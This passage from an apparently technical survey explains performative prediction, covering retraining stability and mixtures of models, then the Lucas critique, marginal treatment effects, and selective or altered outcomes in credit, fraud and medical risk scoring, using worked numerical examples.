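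Adding z²/2 to the loss in this example turns it into half the squared error, (z − θ)²/2. The added term doesn't contain θ, so every retraining step stays the same, and 0 is still the only stable model. But 0 now has the lowest performative risk instead of the highest. On a fixed dataset, any term that depends only on outcomes, such as the lender's loss from defaults, is the same for every candidate model, so it doesn't affect the fit. Once the model influences outcomes, that term can determine which model is best, but retraining still doesn't account for it.

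Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point out that an institution can check whether its current model is stable by collecting data under it, fitting the best model to those data, and seeing whether the new model does any better on them. No such check exists for optimality, because the current data generally contain no information about how another model would perform once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs. A model's stability may mean only that the data it shaped don't contradict it.

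### Simulated credit applicants

Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining on a credit-scoring simulation. They used data on 18,357 people from a public Kaggle dataset, chosen so that about 45 percent had defaulted. They let applicants change three of the ten features: the share of available credit in use, the number of open credit lines and the number of real estate loans. The lender fitted a logistic regression with a penalty on large coefficients, which makes the loss strongly convex.

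The researchers assumed that applicants know the model and want a low predicted risk, but incur a penalty of ‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε) for moving their features from x to x′. A larger ε lowers the penalty for any given change. An applicant's best response is to change each adjustable feature by −ε times its coefficient. Every applicant makes the same change, whether or not it would affect the lender's decision, and the change does not affect whether they default.

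Retraining converged within a few rounds for small values of ε and diverged for large ones. In a two-feature version, where the researchers could plot the performative risk of every model, retraining stopped close to the optimal model when ε was small and oscillated when it was large. Only one value tried in the main experiment, ε = 0.01, met the theorem's condition. The condition guarantees convergence even in the worst case, so retraining on a particular population can converge at much larger values of ε. Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, adapted the same simulator and found convergence at ε = 1 and ε = 25.

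These experiments use real defaults and initial features, but they assume a rule for how applicants respond. The simulations show how retraining behaves if applicants follow that rule. They don't measure how far actual applicants would go to lower their scores, so a lender can't use them to determine which ε applies to its own customers.

### Populations that respond slowly

The distribution map assumes that people have finished reacting before the institution retrains. Brown and colleagues replace it with a transition map, in which the next distribution depends on both the new model and the previous distribution. An equilibrium is then a model and a distribution such that the distribution stays the same while the model is in use, and the model has the lowest loss on that distribution.

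Memory makes convergence harder to guarantee. Brown and colleagues require ε(1 + β/γ) < 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the model and the previous data. They show by example that the stricter condition is necessary. Suppose each outcome is 1 + 0.6 × the forecast. Retraining, which uses the last outcome as the next forecast, converges to 2.5. If each outcome is instead 1 + 0.6 × the forecast + 0.6 × the previous outcome, the outcomes under retraining grow without limit (1, 2.2, 3.64, 5.37 and so on).

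Slow responses can also make a model look stable too early. Suppose the lender in the loan example deploys θ = 0.2 and checks it when only a tenth of the loans on file have the new prices. The best fit to that file is 0.204, so the model seems to need almost no change. Once all the loans on file have the new prices, the best fit is 0.24. Right after a launch, the model that was best on the old data always passes a stability check, because the data haven't changed yet.

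An institution could wait until the data settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues simulated this with three equal groups of loan applicants. One group responded to the current model, one to the previous model and one to the model before that. Waiting three rounds for all groups to catch up took fewer retrainings to converge at ε = 1 and ε = 25, but retraining every round converged in fewer rounds. With ε = 25, the fastest group received 2.37 percent more favorable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds when the lender retrained every round, and 2.09 percent more when it waited. The groups started out identical, so only their different response speeds caused the gap.

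For a population that responds slowly, Brown and colleagues define the best model as the one with the lowest loss once the institution has used it long enough for the data to settle. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this loss the long-term performative risk. Brown and colleagues add that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists, let alone measure its sensitivity. They recommend reading their theorems as statements about what happens if the population's response is weak enough.

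### Strong feedback and outside drift

On many platforms the response is strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video service that shows a video more prominently when it predicts a long watch time. If the average watch time is q + 3f, where q is the video's quality and f is the prediction, plain retraining diverges. For a video with q = 1, the predictions are 0, 1, 4, 13 and so on. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions makes retraining converge however strong the feedback is. With a penalty of 6f² added to the squared error, each new prediction is (q + 3f)/7, and the predictions approach q/4.

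These predictions rank the videos correctly by quality, but they are far too low, since watch time is then 1.75q, seven times the forecast. The ranking depends on the feedback being equally strong for every video. If a video with q = 0.8 had a feedback coefficient of 5, its prediction would settle at 0.4, above the 0.25 for the better video with q = 1.

Hardt also shows that when the response is linear, as it is here, two retraining steps are enough to measure the feedback. In the loan example, the first three models are 0, 0.2 and 0.24, so the changes are 0.2 and 0.04. Dividing the second change by the first gives ε = 0.2. The lender can then calculate μ = 0.2 and go directly to the stable model. In this example it could also calculate the optimal model, because μ and ε determine the performative risk of every θ.

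The calculation fails if anything else changes in the meantime. Suppose the economy weakens slightly before the second retraining, and μ rises from 0.20 to 0.22 as a result. The third model is then 0.26, and the lender infers that ε is 0.3. It uses this value to calculate an optimal model of 0.5, but the true optimum is now 0.37. Deploying 0.5 gives a loss of 0.180, worse than the stable model's 0.174.

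When the world drifts, the stable model changes from period to period. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, describe each period's data as a mixture in which a share α comes from an outside source that the model doesn't affect and the rest responds to the model. The outside share dilutes the feedback. If it is always at least one half, for example, retraining tolerates twice the usual sensitivity. But retraining always moves toward the previous period's stable model. Lee and Zrnic prove that the total excess loss, compared with using the right stable model in every period, is at most proportional to the initial distance plus the total distance that the stable model moves.

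They illustrate this with 30,000 credit card customers and, again, an assumed response. A larger outside share made retraining worse at keeping up when the outside source changed at random every round, but better when the source stayed fixed. Both results describe how closely retraining follows the stable model, which may be far from optimal.

### Mixtures of models

Until recently, every guarantee of stability needed a limit on the response, because a stable model may not exist without one. Anagnostides and colleagues showed in 2026 that even when a stable model exists, finding it can be PPAD-hard if εβ/γ is above 1. PPAD-hard problems, such as computing Nash equilibria, have no known efficient algorithm.

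Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid both obstacles by letting the institution draw a model at random from a mixture of several models each time it scores a person. The mixture is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the combined data. They prove that an institution can reach a stable mixture, to any desired accuracy, for every distribution map, including maps with cutoffs.

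Any no-regret algorithm can be used to choose the models, and the stable mixture gives equal weight to every model deployed. Regret is the total loss of the models deployed so far, minus the total loss that the best single model would have had on the same cases. An algorithm has no regret if regret divided by the number of rounds T shrinks toward zero. Retraining on all past data, instead of only the latest batch, has this property when the loss is strongly convex. The mixture is stable because low regret means that no single model would have done much better on the observed cases. Those cases are random draws from the data that the deployed models produced, and the sampling error cancels out on average.

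If the agency that alternated between 0 and 1 instead retrains on all past outcomes, its forecasts are 0, 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and so on, approaching 1/2. About half of the outcomes are 1, so no fixed forecast would have done much better. In this case the mixture also approaches the optimal forecast.

For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the guaranteed accuracy of this approach improves with the square root of the number of deployments, so ten times the accuracy takes a hundred times as many. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, the same researchers reduce the number to roughly d × log(1/a), where d is the number of parameters and a is the allowed error. Their procedure deploys a model, measures the average gradient of the loss on the resulting data, and discards the part of the parameter range that lies in the direction of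 that gradient. When the remaining range is small enough, it calculates how much weight to give each deployed model. They also prove that for high accuracy no method can do much better in the worst case.

Halving the error now takes a fixed number of extra deployments, roughly proportional to d. In Jagadeesan and colleagues' search for an optimal model, each halving multiplies the number of deployments needed.

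A lender might still hesitate to use a mixture, because two applicants with identical files could get different interest rates by chance. If εβ/γ is at most 1, the lender can avoid this by averaging the parameters of the models in the mixture that the newer procedure finds, which gives a single stable model. The theory assumes that people respond to the model that scored them. Applicants who prepare before they apply can't know which model the lender will draw, so they may respond to the mixture as a whole. The theory also requires a convex loss, which rules out most neural networks. Farina and Perdomo give a non-convex example in which, for every mixture, some single model has a loss at least 0.25 lower than the mixture's on the data that the mixture produces.

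### Stability as evidence of quality

The new results make stability easier to reach, but weaker as evidence that a model is good. When the response is weak, a stable model is close to the optimal one, within a distance of 2Lε/γ. The 2026 theorems drop the limit on ε, so they no longer guarantee this closeness. If a no-regret procedure reaches stability however borrowers respond, a lender can't learn anything about their response from seeing its models become stable. Farina and Perdomo note that stable solutions can have the highest performative risk of any model, and they leave open which distribution maps make stable models optimal.

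In Perdomo's example from the first section, an event is one percentage point more likely than any forecast up to 50 percent and one point less likely than any higher forecast. A forecaster who starts at 0 sees the event 1 percent of the time and retrains to 1 percent, then sees it 2 percent of the time, and so on. After 50 retrainings the forecast reaches 50 percent, then alternates between 50 and 51. Each increase corrects a one-point error, but the squared loss rises from 0.01 to about 0.25. An equal mixture of the 50 and 51 percent forecasts is almost exactly stable.

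A model that fails a stability check isn't necessarily bad either. In the loan example, the apparent reduction in loss from retraining is 0.0016 when the lender uses θ = 0.2 and 0.0044 when it uses the optimal model. The optimal model looks worse by this measure, although its deployed loss is lower.

A lender can partly protect itself by recording the deployed loss after every retraining and returning to an earlier model if the loss rises. In Perdomo's example, this would expose the problem within a few rounds. But a recession can also raise the loss, and the record covers only models the lender has already used. Refitting keeps a model accurate under current policy without showing what a different policy would do. The economist Robert Lucas made the same objection to the forecasting models of the 1970s.

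## The Lucas critique and econometric policy evaluation

By the early 1970s, economists routinely compared government policies by simulation. They fitted a large system of equations to past data, entered a planned tax cut or faster money supply growth, and read off the simulated output, prices and employment. Lucas (1976) argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* that these simulations could not show what a new policy would do, even if the same equations forecast the next few quarters very well.

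### Fixed parameters and constant refitting

The framework that Lucas attacked describes the economy by an equation of the form

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b, eₜ).

Here y is the state of the economy, x is the set of outside influences, including those the government controls, and e is random shocks. The parameters b (θ in the original) describe people's behavior, such as the share of an extra dollar that households spend. An economist estimates b from past data and then treats a policy as a list of future values of x. If b never changes, more data always improve the estimate, and very accurate short-term forecasts are evidence that long-term simulations are reliable.

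Forecasters treated the parameter b as if it changed over time. Lucas observed that they rarely used the data from 1929 to 1946, although these were easy to get. They kept re-estimating their equations, and when an equation had predicted too high for several quarters, they lowered its intercept by the average error. He didn't blame them, since the adjustments improved the forecasts. But the adjustments fit a different theory, proposed by Thomas Cooley and Edward Prescott, in which b takes a small random step every period. Under this theory, recent data deserve the most weight, and forecasters can predict the next quarter well. But if each step has variance s², the change in b over n periods has variance ns², which grows without limit as n increases. A good forecast for next quarter is therefore no evidence that a simulation of the next ten years is informative.

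Lucas thought that part of the drift was a response to policy. The parameters in b summarize decision rules, and sensible decisions depend on what people expect, which depends on how the government behaves. One of his examples is household spending. Suppose, with invented numbers, that incomes fluctuate, so households spend only 30 cents of an extra dollar in the first year and 90 cents once they see that the raise will last. An equation fitted to their records predicts that a permanent supplement of $100 a year will raise spending by $30 in the first year. If the government announces the supplement and households believe it will last, they will spend $90 more in the first year.

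### The investment tax credit

In 1967, Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson estimated how much a tax credit for new equipment raises investment. They treated every credit as permanent. But governments used the credit to fight recessions by getting firms to invest now instead of later, which works only if firms expect the credit to end.

Lucas compared the two cases with a cost of capital of 14 percent a year and depreciation of 15 percent. With a 10 percent credit, a $100 machine costs a firm $90, and the $10 saving is worth $11.40 a year later. By then, 85 percent of the machine is left. If the credit is permanent, that remainder is worth $8.50 less than it would be without a credit, because buyers can still get new equipment at the discount. The firm's net gain is $2.90.

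Suppose the credit is available every other year and firms know it. A firm that buys in a credit year gains the full $11.40, since equipment will return to its normal price a year later. A firm that buys in a year without the credit gets no discount and also loses $8.50, because the credit is about to return. The difference between the two years is $19.90, or 6.9 times $2.90. In Lucas's model, the amount of equipment firms want rises in proportion to this gain, so switching the credit on raises investment by about 7 times the standard estimate.

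In general, let r be the cost of capital and δ the depreciation rate. Let q be the chance that a credit now absent will be available next year, and p the chance that a credit now available will continue. The ratio of the true effect to the standard estimate is

[1 + r + (q − p)(1 − δ)] / (r + δ).

For a credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, q is 1/5 and p is 0. The ratio is 1.31/0.29, or about 4.5.

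These ratios compare years with and without the credit in an economy where firms know the pattern, so they don't measure the effect of introducing it. For a single year's credit that nobody foresaw or expects again, the gain is $11.40, or 3.9 times the standard figure. Lucas also assumed that firms adjust their equipment fully within a year, and he expected a more realistic delay to reduce the 4.5 somewhat. He didn't offer a corrected estimate for the actual 1962 credit. To do so, he would have needed to know what rule firms believed the government was following, and the credit was new.

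### A deployed score as a policy

Lucas proposed replacing the fixed b with a function. The government follows a rule with parameters λ, and behavior depends on the rule:

yₜ₊₁ = F(yₜ, xₜ, b(λ), eₜ).

To evaluate a policy, the economist compares values of λ and has to estimate how b varies with λ. In scoring, λ corresponds to the deployed model θ, including the rule for pricing loans or choosing investigations. The behavior b(θ) includes, for example, how carefully claimants report their income. The distribution map D(θ) gives the distribution of the data produced by this behavior and the institution's own decisions. An offline evaluation of a new model θ on data collected under the current model φ makes the mistake Lucas described, because it changes the model but keeps the behavior b(φ).

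In the loan example, the stable model's forecasts match the default rates exactly, and its loss is 0.1875. The optimal model has a loss of 0.194 on the data the stable model produces, so switching to it looks harmful, even though the optimal model would have a lower loss once deployed.

Retraining resembles the constant refitting that Lucas observed, since both keep a model close to recent behavior without explaining why behavior changed. But a lender that refits its score also changes the prices of its loans, so each correction is a new policy, whereas refitting a model of the economy doesn't change the tax code. In Cooley and Prescott's model, the parameters move in random steps that don't depend on the forecaster's actions.

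Credit scoring also differs from economic policy in that no single household in Lucas's examples can change the policy it faces, whereas a loan applicant can change her own score. The strategic classification literature models applicants' incentive to do so directly. Evaluators of individual scores also have more variation to study, because a lender has thousands of borrowers whom it treated differently in the same month, while a country has one history with a few changes of policy.

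Lucas thought that outsiders could predict people's responses to a policy only if both groups understood it in the same way. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence." Agencies often keep fraud scores secret to make them harder to evade. Claimants then learn about the rule slowly, from rumor and experience, and Lucas expected responses to be unpredictable under those conditions. Publishing the rule could make claimants' response easier to predict, but also larger.

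Finally, a score can change the data without changing anyone's expectations, by affecting the price of a loan or whose outcomes the lender sees. D(θ) can therefore vary with θ even when Lucas's b is constant, so a model of people's expectations covers only part of the problem.

### The Keynesian modelers' replies

Economists debated the critique mainly in connection with the Phillips curve, the tendency of unemployment to be low when inflation is high. In Lucas's account, output rises above trend only when inflation is higher than people expected. Suppose people expect inflation of 2 percent, its past average, and each percentage point above that raises output by half a percent. A year of 4 percent inflation then puts output 1 percent above trend. An economist who fits a line to such years will conclude that steady inflation of 6 percent would keep output 2 percent above trend, but output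 will return to trend once people expect 6 percent.

In the 1970s, American inflation and unemployment rose together. Lucas and Thomas Sargent called the Keynesian models' predictions for that decade "econometric failure on a grand scale" (quoted in Goutsmedt, Pinzon-Fuchs and colleagues, *Criticizing the Lucas Critique*, 2015). *Reacting to the Lucas Critique* (2019), by the same historians, collects the Keynesians' replies, few of which disputed the logic. Franco Modigliani, who had helped to answer Morgenstern in 1954, said he objected to the applications, not the principle. Edmond Malinvaud thought Lucas's small models showed only a possibility. Alan Blinder complained that one had only to "scream mindlessly, 'Lucas critique!' and the conversation ends."

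The Keynesians had another explanation for the 1970s. Lawrence Klein found that his group's model produced rising inflation together with rising unemployment when he put in a jump in food or fuel prices. In Otto Eckstein's simulations with a different model, only the energy crisis reproduced both. Neither result depended on a change in how people respond to policy. In a 1982 letter to Stanley Fischer, Lucas distinguished whether changing parameters seriously undermine policy simulations from whether they caused the forecast errors of the 1970s. The oil shock is evidence about what caused the forecast errors, but it doesn't show that the policy simulations were sound.

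Other replies tested the parameters directly. Blinder fitted inflation to its own past values for 1955 to 1987 and found no significant change in the coefficients. Olivier Blanchard found that the Phillips curve changed little after the Federal Reserve tightened policy under Paul Volcker in 1979, at least until 1982, but that the relation between short-term and long-term interest rates did change. Bennett McCallum objected that people may not have believed the Federal Reserve's commitment, in which case Lucas's argument wouldn't imply an immediate shift.

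### Testing whether behavior has changed

Lucas and Sargent agreed that whether a given model still holds after a policy change is an empirical question. Many of their followers tried to build models that would, using "deep" parameters that describe people's preferences and firms' technology instead of past patterns of behavior. Estrella and Fuhrer (1999), in *Are "Deep" Parameters Stable?*, point out that such a model can also break down if it misdescribes people's goals, their constraints or how they form expectations. They compared models in which people look ahead with models based only on past values, and checked for breaks when Federal Reserve policy changed in 1979, 1982 and 1987. The backward-looking models fit the data much better, and some of the forward-looking ones appeared less stable. *Are taste and technology parameters stable?* also reports extensive instability in a standard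 model built on deep parameters.

Estrella and Fuhrer warn that failing to find a break doesn't prove a model is stable, and that a model that stayed stable through past policy changes may not stay stable through a larger one. In *Testing for the Lucas Critique*, Lindé (2001) simulated an economy in which the critique was true and important. The usual test, which checks whether the coefficients of a behavioral equation stay constant when policy changes, couldn't detect that the critique held in samples of realistic size.

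Rudebusch (2002), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, ran a similar experiment with what he considered a more realistic model and with policy shifts as large as those the Federal Reserve had actually made. People in his simulated economy looked ahead, so the coefficients of a backward-looking model shifted, but usually not by much. He concluded that the apparent stability of such models is compatible with Lucas's argument. Lubik and Surico (2006), in *The Lucas Critique and the Stability of Empirical Models*, found that tests can also give weak results because they assume a change of policy leaves the size of the random errors unchanged, when it can change that too. When they allowed for different error sizes before and after the policy change of the early 1980s, they found evidence of instability in the American data.

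A lender faces the same difficulty. In the loan example with ε = 0.2, suppose the lender replaces θ = 0.2 with θ = 0.24. The slope that best fits the data changes from 0.24 to 0.248. With 2,000 loans in each period, the standard error of this change is about 0.014, so the lender would almost certainly see nothing unusual. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, it would need about 47,000 loans in each period, and nothing else could change between periods. A lender that has made only small changes to its score may therefore find that its coefficients are stable and still be wrong about the effect of a large change.

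### Invariance to a stated class of changes

Econometricians were familiar with the problem long before Lucas's 1976 paper. In 1938, Ragnar Frisch called a relationship autonomous if it would stay the same when other relationships in the economy changed, and treated autonomy as a matter of degree. Jacob Marschak wrote in 1953 that a government has to allow for changes in structure when it predicts the effects of its decisions. But Goutsmedt and colleagues note that he expected few policies to cause such changes.

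In 1962, Leonid Hurwicz made the idea more precise by defining a relationship as structural for a class of changes if it stays the same under every change in that class. A lender that calls its default model policy-invariant therefore has to specify which changes it means. The relation between income and default at a given interest rate might hold after a small change in the approval cutoff but fail when lenders change how they screen borrowers, as happened with models of subprime mortgages.

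Marschak also observed that many decisions don't require knowing every parameter. James Heckman later named this Marschak's maxim. In *Comparing IV with Structural Models*, Heckman and Urzua state it as a rule that researchers should choose the method that answers a well-defined question with the fewest assumptions.

In the loan example, a lender that has always used the stable model θ = 0.25 can estimate only the combination μ + 0.25ε, which equals 0.25. Its data fit μ = 0.2 and ε = 0.2, but they fit μ = 0.25 and ε = 0, or μ = 0.3 and ε = −0.2, equally well. The combination is enough to predict next year's loss under the same model, which is 0.1875 in all three cases. But the loss from deploying θ = 1/3 would be 0.183, 0.194 or 0.206, respectively, so to predict it the lender has to separate the effect of the borrower's features (μ) from the effect of the forecast (ε).

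### Changing a score cutoff

Heckman and Vytlacil (2005), in *Structural Equations, Treatment Effects and Econometric Policy Evaluation*, sort policy questions by how much one must assume to answer them. An agency might ask what its present fraud checks achieve, what the same checks would achieve in another region, or what an untried kind of check would achieve. Comparing treated with untreated people can answer the first question under fairly weak assumptions. Answering the other two requires some relationship that stays the same in the new setting.

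Researchers can predict the effect of an untried policy only if it also resembles something that has varied in the past. Heckman and Vytlacil give the example of charging tuition where education has been free. If students respond to a dollar of tuition as they do to a dollar of some other cost, researchers can use past differences in that cost to predict the effect of tuition. Similarly, a lender that has never charged an application fee could predict its effect from how borrowers responded to past differences in interest costs, if borrowers treat the two kinds of cost alike.

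The central quantity in their framework is the marginal treatment effect, the average effect of a treatment on people at a particular margin of receiving it. Suppose a benefits agency phones some claimants early to check their income figures. Rank the claims from u = 0, the first the agency would phone, to u = 1, the last. The ranking reflects the fraud score and anything else that caseworkers notice in the file. An office that phones a share p of claimants phones those with u up to p. Write Y₁ for the overpayment on a claim if the agency phones and Y₀ for the overpayment if it doesn't. Then

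MTE(u) = the average of Y₁ − Y₀ among claims at rank u.

Suppose a call at rank u reduces the overpayment by $400 × (1 − u), so MTE(u) = −$400 × (1 − u). The agency now phones 20 percent of claimants and is considering lowering the score cutoff to phone 30 percent. Each call costs $330 in staff time.

| Claims | Average saving per call |
|---|---|
| All claims | $200 |
| Those the agency phones now | $360 |
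| Those at the present cutoff | $320 |
| Those it would add by phoning 30 percent | $300 |
| A random draw from those it doesn't phone now | $160 |

The present calls save more than they cost, but making more calls would lose money because each additional call would save only $300. The $300 is the size of the policy-relevant treatment effect, which is the change in the average outcome from one policy to another, divided by the change in the share of people treated. This effect is an average of marginal treatment effects, weighted by how much the policy changes treatment at each rank.

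The agency can estimate it if otherwise similar offices already phone different shares of claimants. Under these assumptions, if the average overpayment would be $500 without calls, it is $428 in offices that phone 20 percent of claimants and $398 in offices that phone 30 percent. Dividing the $30 difference by the 0.1 difference in shares gives $300. As the difference in shares shrinks, this ratio approaches the effect at a single rank. But offices that phone between 20 and 30 percent of claimants provide no evidence about the effect of phoning 60 percent. *Estimating the heterogeneous health and well-being returns to social participation* applies the same method and limits its estimates to the range of treatment probabilities in its data.

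For a small change in the cutoff, the agency needs to know only the effect at the current margin, which is $320 per call. Carneiro, Heckman and Vytlacil (2010), in *Evaluating Marginal Policy Changes*, show that the effects of marginal changes are easier to estimate than the usual averages, but depend on the direction of the change. If the agency chose its extra calls by lottery from the claims it doesn't phone now, each extra call would save $160 instead of $320.

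The effect of a call can vary freely from claim to claim, but the comparison requires all offices to rank similar claims in the same way. If they don't, an office that phones more people may still skip some claimants another office would phone. Replacing the score is harder to evaluate than moving its cutoff, because a new score reorders the claims. The agency would need to know how the effect varies with rank for claims with different features, not just on average across all claims.

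The calculation also assumes that moving the cutoff changes who gets a call but not Y₀ or Y₁. Heckman and Vytlacil follow the usual practice of ignoring any such effect on outcomes. With 10,000 claims, the agency would make 1,000 more calls, saving $300,000 at a cost of $330,000. But if claimants heard about the extra calls and reported more carefully, overpayments might also fall on the 7,000 claims that still get no call. A fall of only $10 per claim would save another $70,000 and turn the $30,000 loss into a $40,000 gain.

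If claimants respond to the calling rate of their own office, the comparison of offices captures this saving. The difference between offices then includes the more careful reporting, so it gives the right total for moving an office from 20 to 30 percent, but it no longer measures the effect of a call on the person who receives it. If news spreads across all offices, the comparison misses the saving. In either case, the agency has to know the average overpayment for all claims, including those it never phoned about, but agencies usually establish an overpayment only where they investigate.

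## Outcomes hidden or altered by decisions based on the score

A lender that rejects an applicant doesn't observe whether that person would have repaid the loan, and charging a high interest rate may change whether a borrower repays. Both problems make the lender's records a poor test of its score.

### Hidden outcomes

Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues formalized the problem of selective labels in 2017, using bail decisions. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a risk score for bail hearings predicts whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit another crime. If the judge detains the defendant before trial, nobody learns whether the defendant would have done either if released. *Ground(less) Truth* (2023) describes child welfare agencies that see some outcomes, such as placement in foster care, only for families they investigate.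 Welfare agencies face the same problem with fraud.

Medical researchers have studied this problem as verification bias since at least 1983. If doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill, the patients with a confirmed diagnosis don't represent all the patients they see. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Corbin and colleagues, who found that evaluating a model only on patients with recorded outcomes can badly misstate its performance in the population it is meant for.

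### Altered outcomes

Suppose a lender scores 1,000 borrowers and labels 100 of them high-risk. If the lender does nothing, 50 of these 100 default, and so do 45 of the other 900. Among all pairs of one defaulter and one borrower who repays, the score ranks 49.7 percent correctly and ties 47.7 percent, so its AUC is 0.497 plus half of 0.477, or about 0.74.

| What the lender does with the 100 | Defaults among the 100 | All defaults | AUC |
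|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 95 | 0.74 |
| Offers help, such as a payment plan | 5 | 50 | 0.50 |
| Charges a higher price | 70 | 115 | 0.79 |

Help prevents 45 defaults and makes the score look no better than chance, whereas the higher price causes 20 defaults and makes the score look better than before.

Squared loss doesn't reveal either change. If the score forecasts 50 percent for the 100 and 5 percent for the rest, its loss is 0.068 in all three rows, because a forecast of 50 percent has a squared error of 0.25 whether or not the person defaults. A calibration check shows that the default rate among the 100 is now 5 or 70 percent. But a lender that sees 5 defaults where it forecast 50 can't tell from that number alone whether the help worked or the score was wrong from the start.

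Retraining on the second row would undo the benefit. Both groups now default at 5 percent, so the new score would be the same for both. The lender would then stop offering payment plans to the 100, and their default rate would return to 50 percent.

### Three kinds of risk

To avoid this, the lender has to decide which outcome the score should predict. Y⁰ is a borrower's outcome without help, and Y¹ is the outcome with help.

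Risk with no intervention is the average of Y⁰ among borrowers with the same features. It suits a lender that wants to find the borrowers most at risk. In the example, it is 50 percent for the 100 borrowers and 5 percent for the others. The lender's actions don't change these values, so the AUC for predicting Y⁰ stays at 0.74 after the help begins.

Risk under a given decision is the average outcome if the lender makes that decision, such as offering help or charging 9 percent interest. Comparing risk with and without help for the same kind of borrower shows who benefits from help, and they may not be the borrowers at highest risk.

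Risk under a new policy is the average outcome when each person gets the decision the policy assigns. It is 9.5, 5.0 and 11.5 percent for the three rows of the table. A lender needs this number to choose among the policies, and no accuracy measure provides it.

A model fitted to all recorded outcomes estimates risk under whatever decisions people made in the past, as Coston, Mishler and colleagues (2019) point out in *Counterfactual Risk Assessments, Evaluation, and Fairness*, so it generally estimates none of the three. It therefore understates the risk without intervention for anyone whom past interventions helped.

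The same mistake can distort comparisons between groups. Coston and colleagues imagine a school where everyone who gets a tutor passes, but only boys get tutors because tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice. A model that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor then has a higher false positive rate for boys, even though it isn't biased against them, because some boys passed only with a tutor's help.

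### Outcome performativity

*Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (Kim and Perdomo, 2022) studies the case where a prediction changes a person's outcome but not the person's features. It writes the probability of the outcome as p*(x, ŷ), where x is the features and ŷ is the prediction or decision. This excludes applicants who rearrange their finances to get a better score, and scores that change who applies. With these cases excluded, the unknown response is a single function rather than a map from each predictor to the data distribution it produces.

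Lenders with opposite goals can both use that function, p*, to choose a price. Suppose half of the 100 high-risk borrowers default if a lender leaves their price alone, and 70 percent default if it raises the price. If the lender's forecasts are calibrated, its squared loss on these borrowers is 0.25 at the current price and 0.21 at the higher one. A lender that wants the lowest squared loss therefore raises the price, while one that wants the fewest defaults leaves it alone.

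Kim and Perdomo call an estimate that gives near-optimal decisions for a whole set of goals a performative omnipredictor. They prove that an algorithm can learn one from data in which the decisions were random, however complicated p* is. The number of cases needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals and decision rules considered, but random decisions are hard to get in the field.

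### Harmful self-fulfilling prophecies

The hospital in the first section withheld radiotherapy from the patients whom radiotherapy helped most, and its model's AUC went up. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, a substantial set of models are both self-fulfilling and harmful. A model is self-fulfilling if its AUC rises or stays level after deployment, and harmful if one kind of patient does worse than before. The setting has one treatment and two kinds of patient, and the mix of patients stays the same. Doctors treat everyone or no one before deployment, and afterward treat only the kind whose predicted probability is above a cutoff.

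Only one kind of patient gets a different treatment, so only that kind's outcomes change. AUC rises if the change widens the gap in outcomes between the two kinds and falls if it narrows the gap. Whether a wider gap is good or bad depends on which kind's outcomes changed.

| Whom doctors treat now | Whom they treated before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | No one | Harm | Benefit |
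| Patients at high risk of a bad outcome | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The radiotherapy hospital is an example of the last row. The 1,000 borrowers are an example of the first, with help or a higher price as the treatment. For the second row, suppose the lender used to give all 1,000 borrowers a payment plan, and the default rate was 50 percent for 100 of them and 5 percent for the other 900. If the lender now withdraws the plan from the 900 and their default rate doubles to 10 percent, AUC falls from 0.74 to 0.65 and 45 more people default. AUC also fell in the earlier example, but 45 fewer people defaulted.

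The conditions for harm do not include the model's AUC on historical data, so passing a validation study does not protect against harm. Harm does not require unusual treatments either. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues kept only treatments that work on average and still found harmful models whose AUC rose by more than 0.1. In some of these cases, the treatment worked about equally well for all patients.

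They also warn that a hospital may make the opposite mistake and withdraw a useful model because its AUC has dropped. In their reading, American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical AI focus on predictive performance, which makes both errors more likely.

The table is reliable only under the theorem's assumptions. If doctors already treated some patients and not others, or if a new drug arrived in the same month, a rise or fall in the AUC no longer shows whether there was harm. The hospital then has to estimate what would have happened to the same patients under other decisions.

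### Weighting the outcomes that remain

An intervention alters one outcome and hides another. Once a borrower has a payment plan, nobody can see whether she would have defaulted without it. Her missing Y⁰ is like the missing outcome of a rejected applicant, and the same methods apply to both. (Lenders call their own methods for rejected applicants reject inference.)

Suppose a lender's staff offered payment plans to some of last year's 1,000 borrowers, and the records look like this:

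| Kind of borrower | Without a plan | Of these, defaulted | With a plan | Of these, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salaried | 480 | 48 | 120 | 6 |
| Self-employed | 100 | 40 | 300 | 15 |

The lender wants to know what share of borrowers would have defaulted if nobody had received a plan. Of the 580 borrowers without one, 88 defaulted, or 15.2 percent. This underestimates the share, because staff gave plans to most of the self-employed borrowers, who are riskier.

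Inverse-probability weighting corrects the mix. A salaried borrower had an 80 percent chance of getting no plan, so each one without a plan counts as 1/0.8 = 1.25 borrowers. A self-employed borrower had a 25 percent chance, so each one counts as 4. The 48 defaults become 60 and the 40 become 160, for a total of 220 out of 1,000, or 22 percent. In symbols, let T be 1 for borrowers with a plan and 0 for the others, and let π(X) be the chance of a plan for someone with features X. The estimate is the average over all borrowers of

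(1 − T)Y / (1 − π(X)).

Another method is to fit a model s₀(X) of the probability of default without a plan and average its predictions over all 1,000 borrowers. If the model correctly predicts 40 percent for the self-employed and 10 percent for the others, the estimate is again 22 percent. If it predicts 30 percent for the self-employed instead, the estimate is 18 percent.

Doubly robust estimation combines the two. It starts from the model's predictions and adds the weighted errors of those predictions wherever the outcome is visible:

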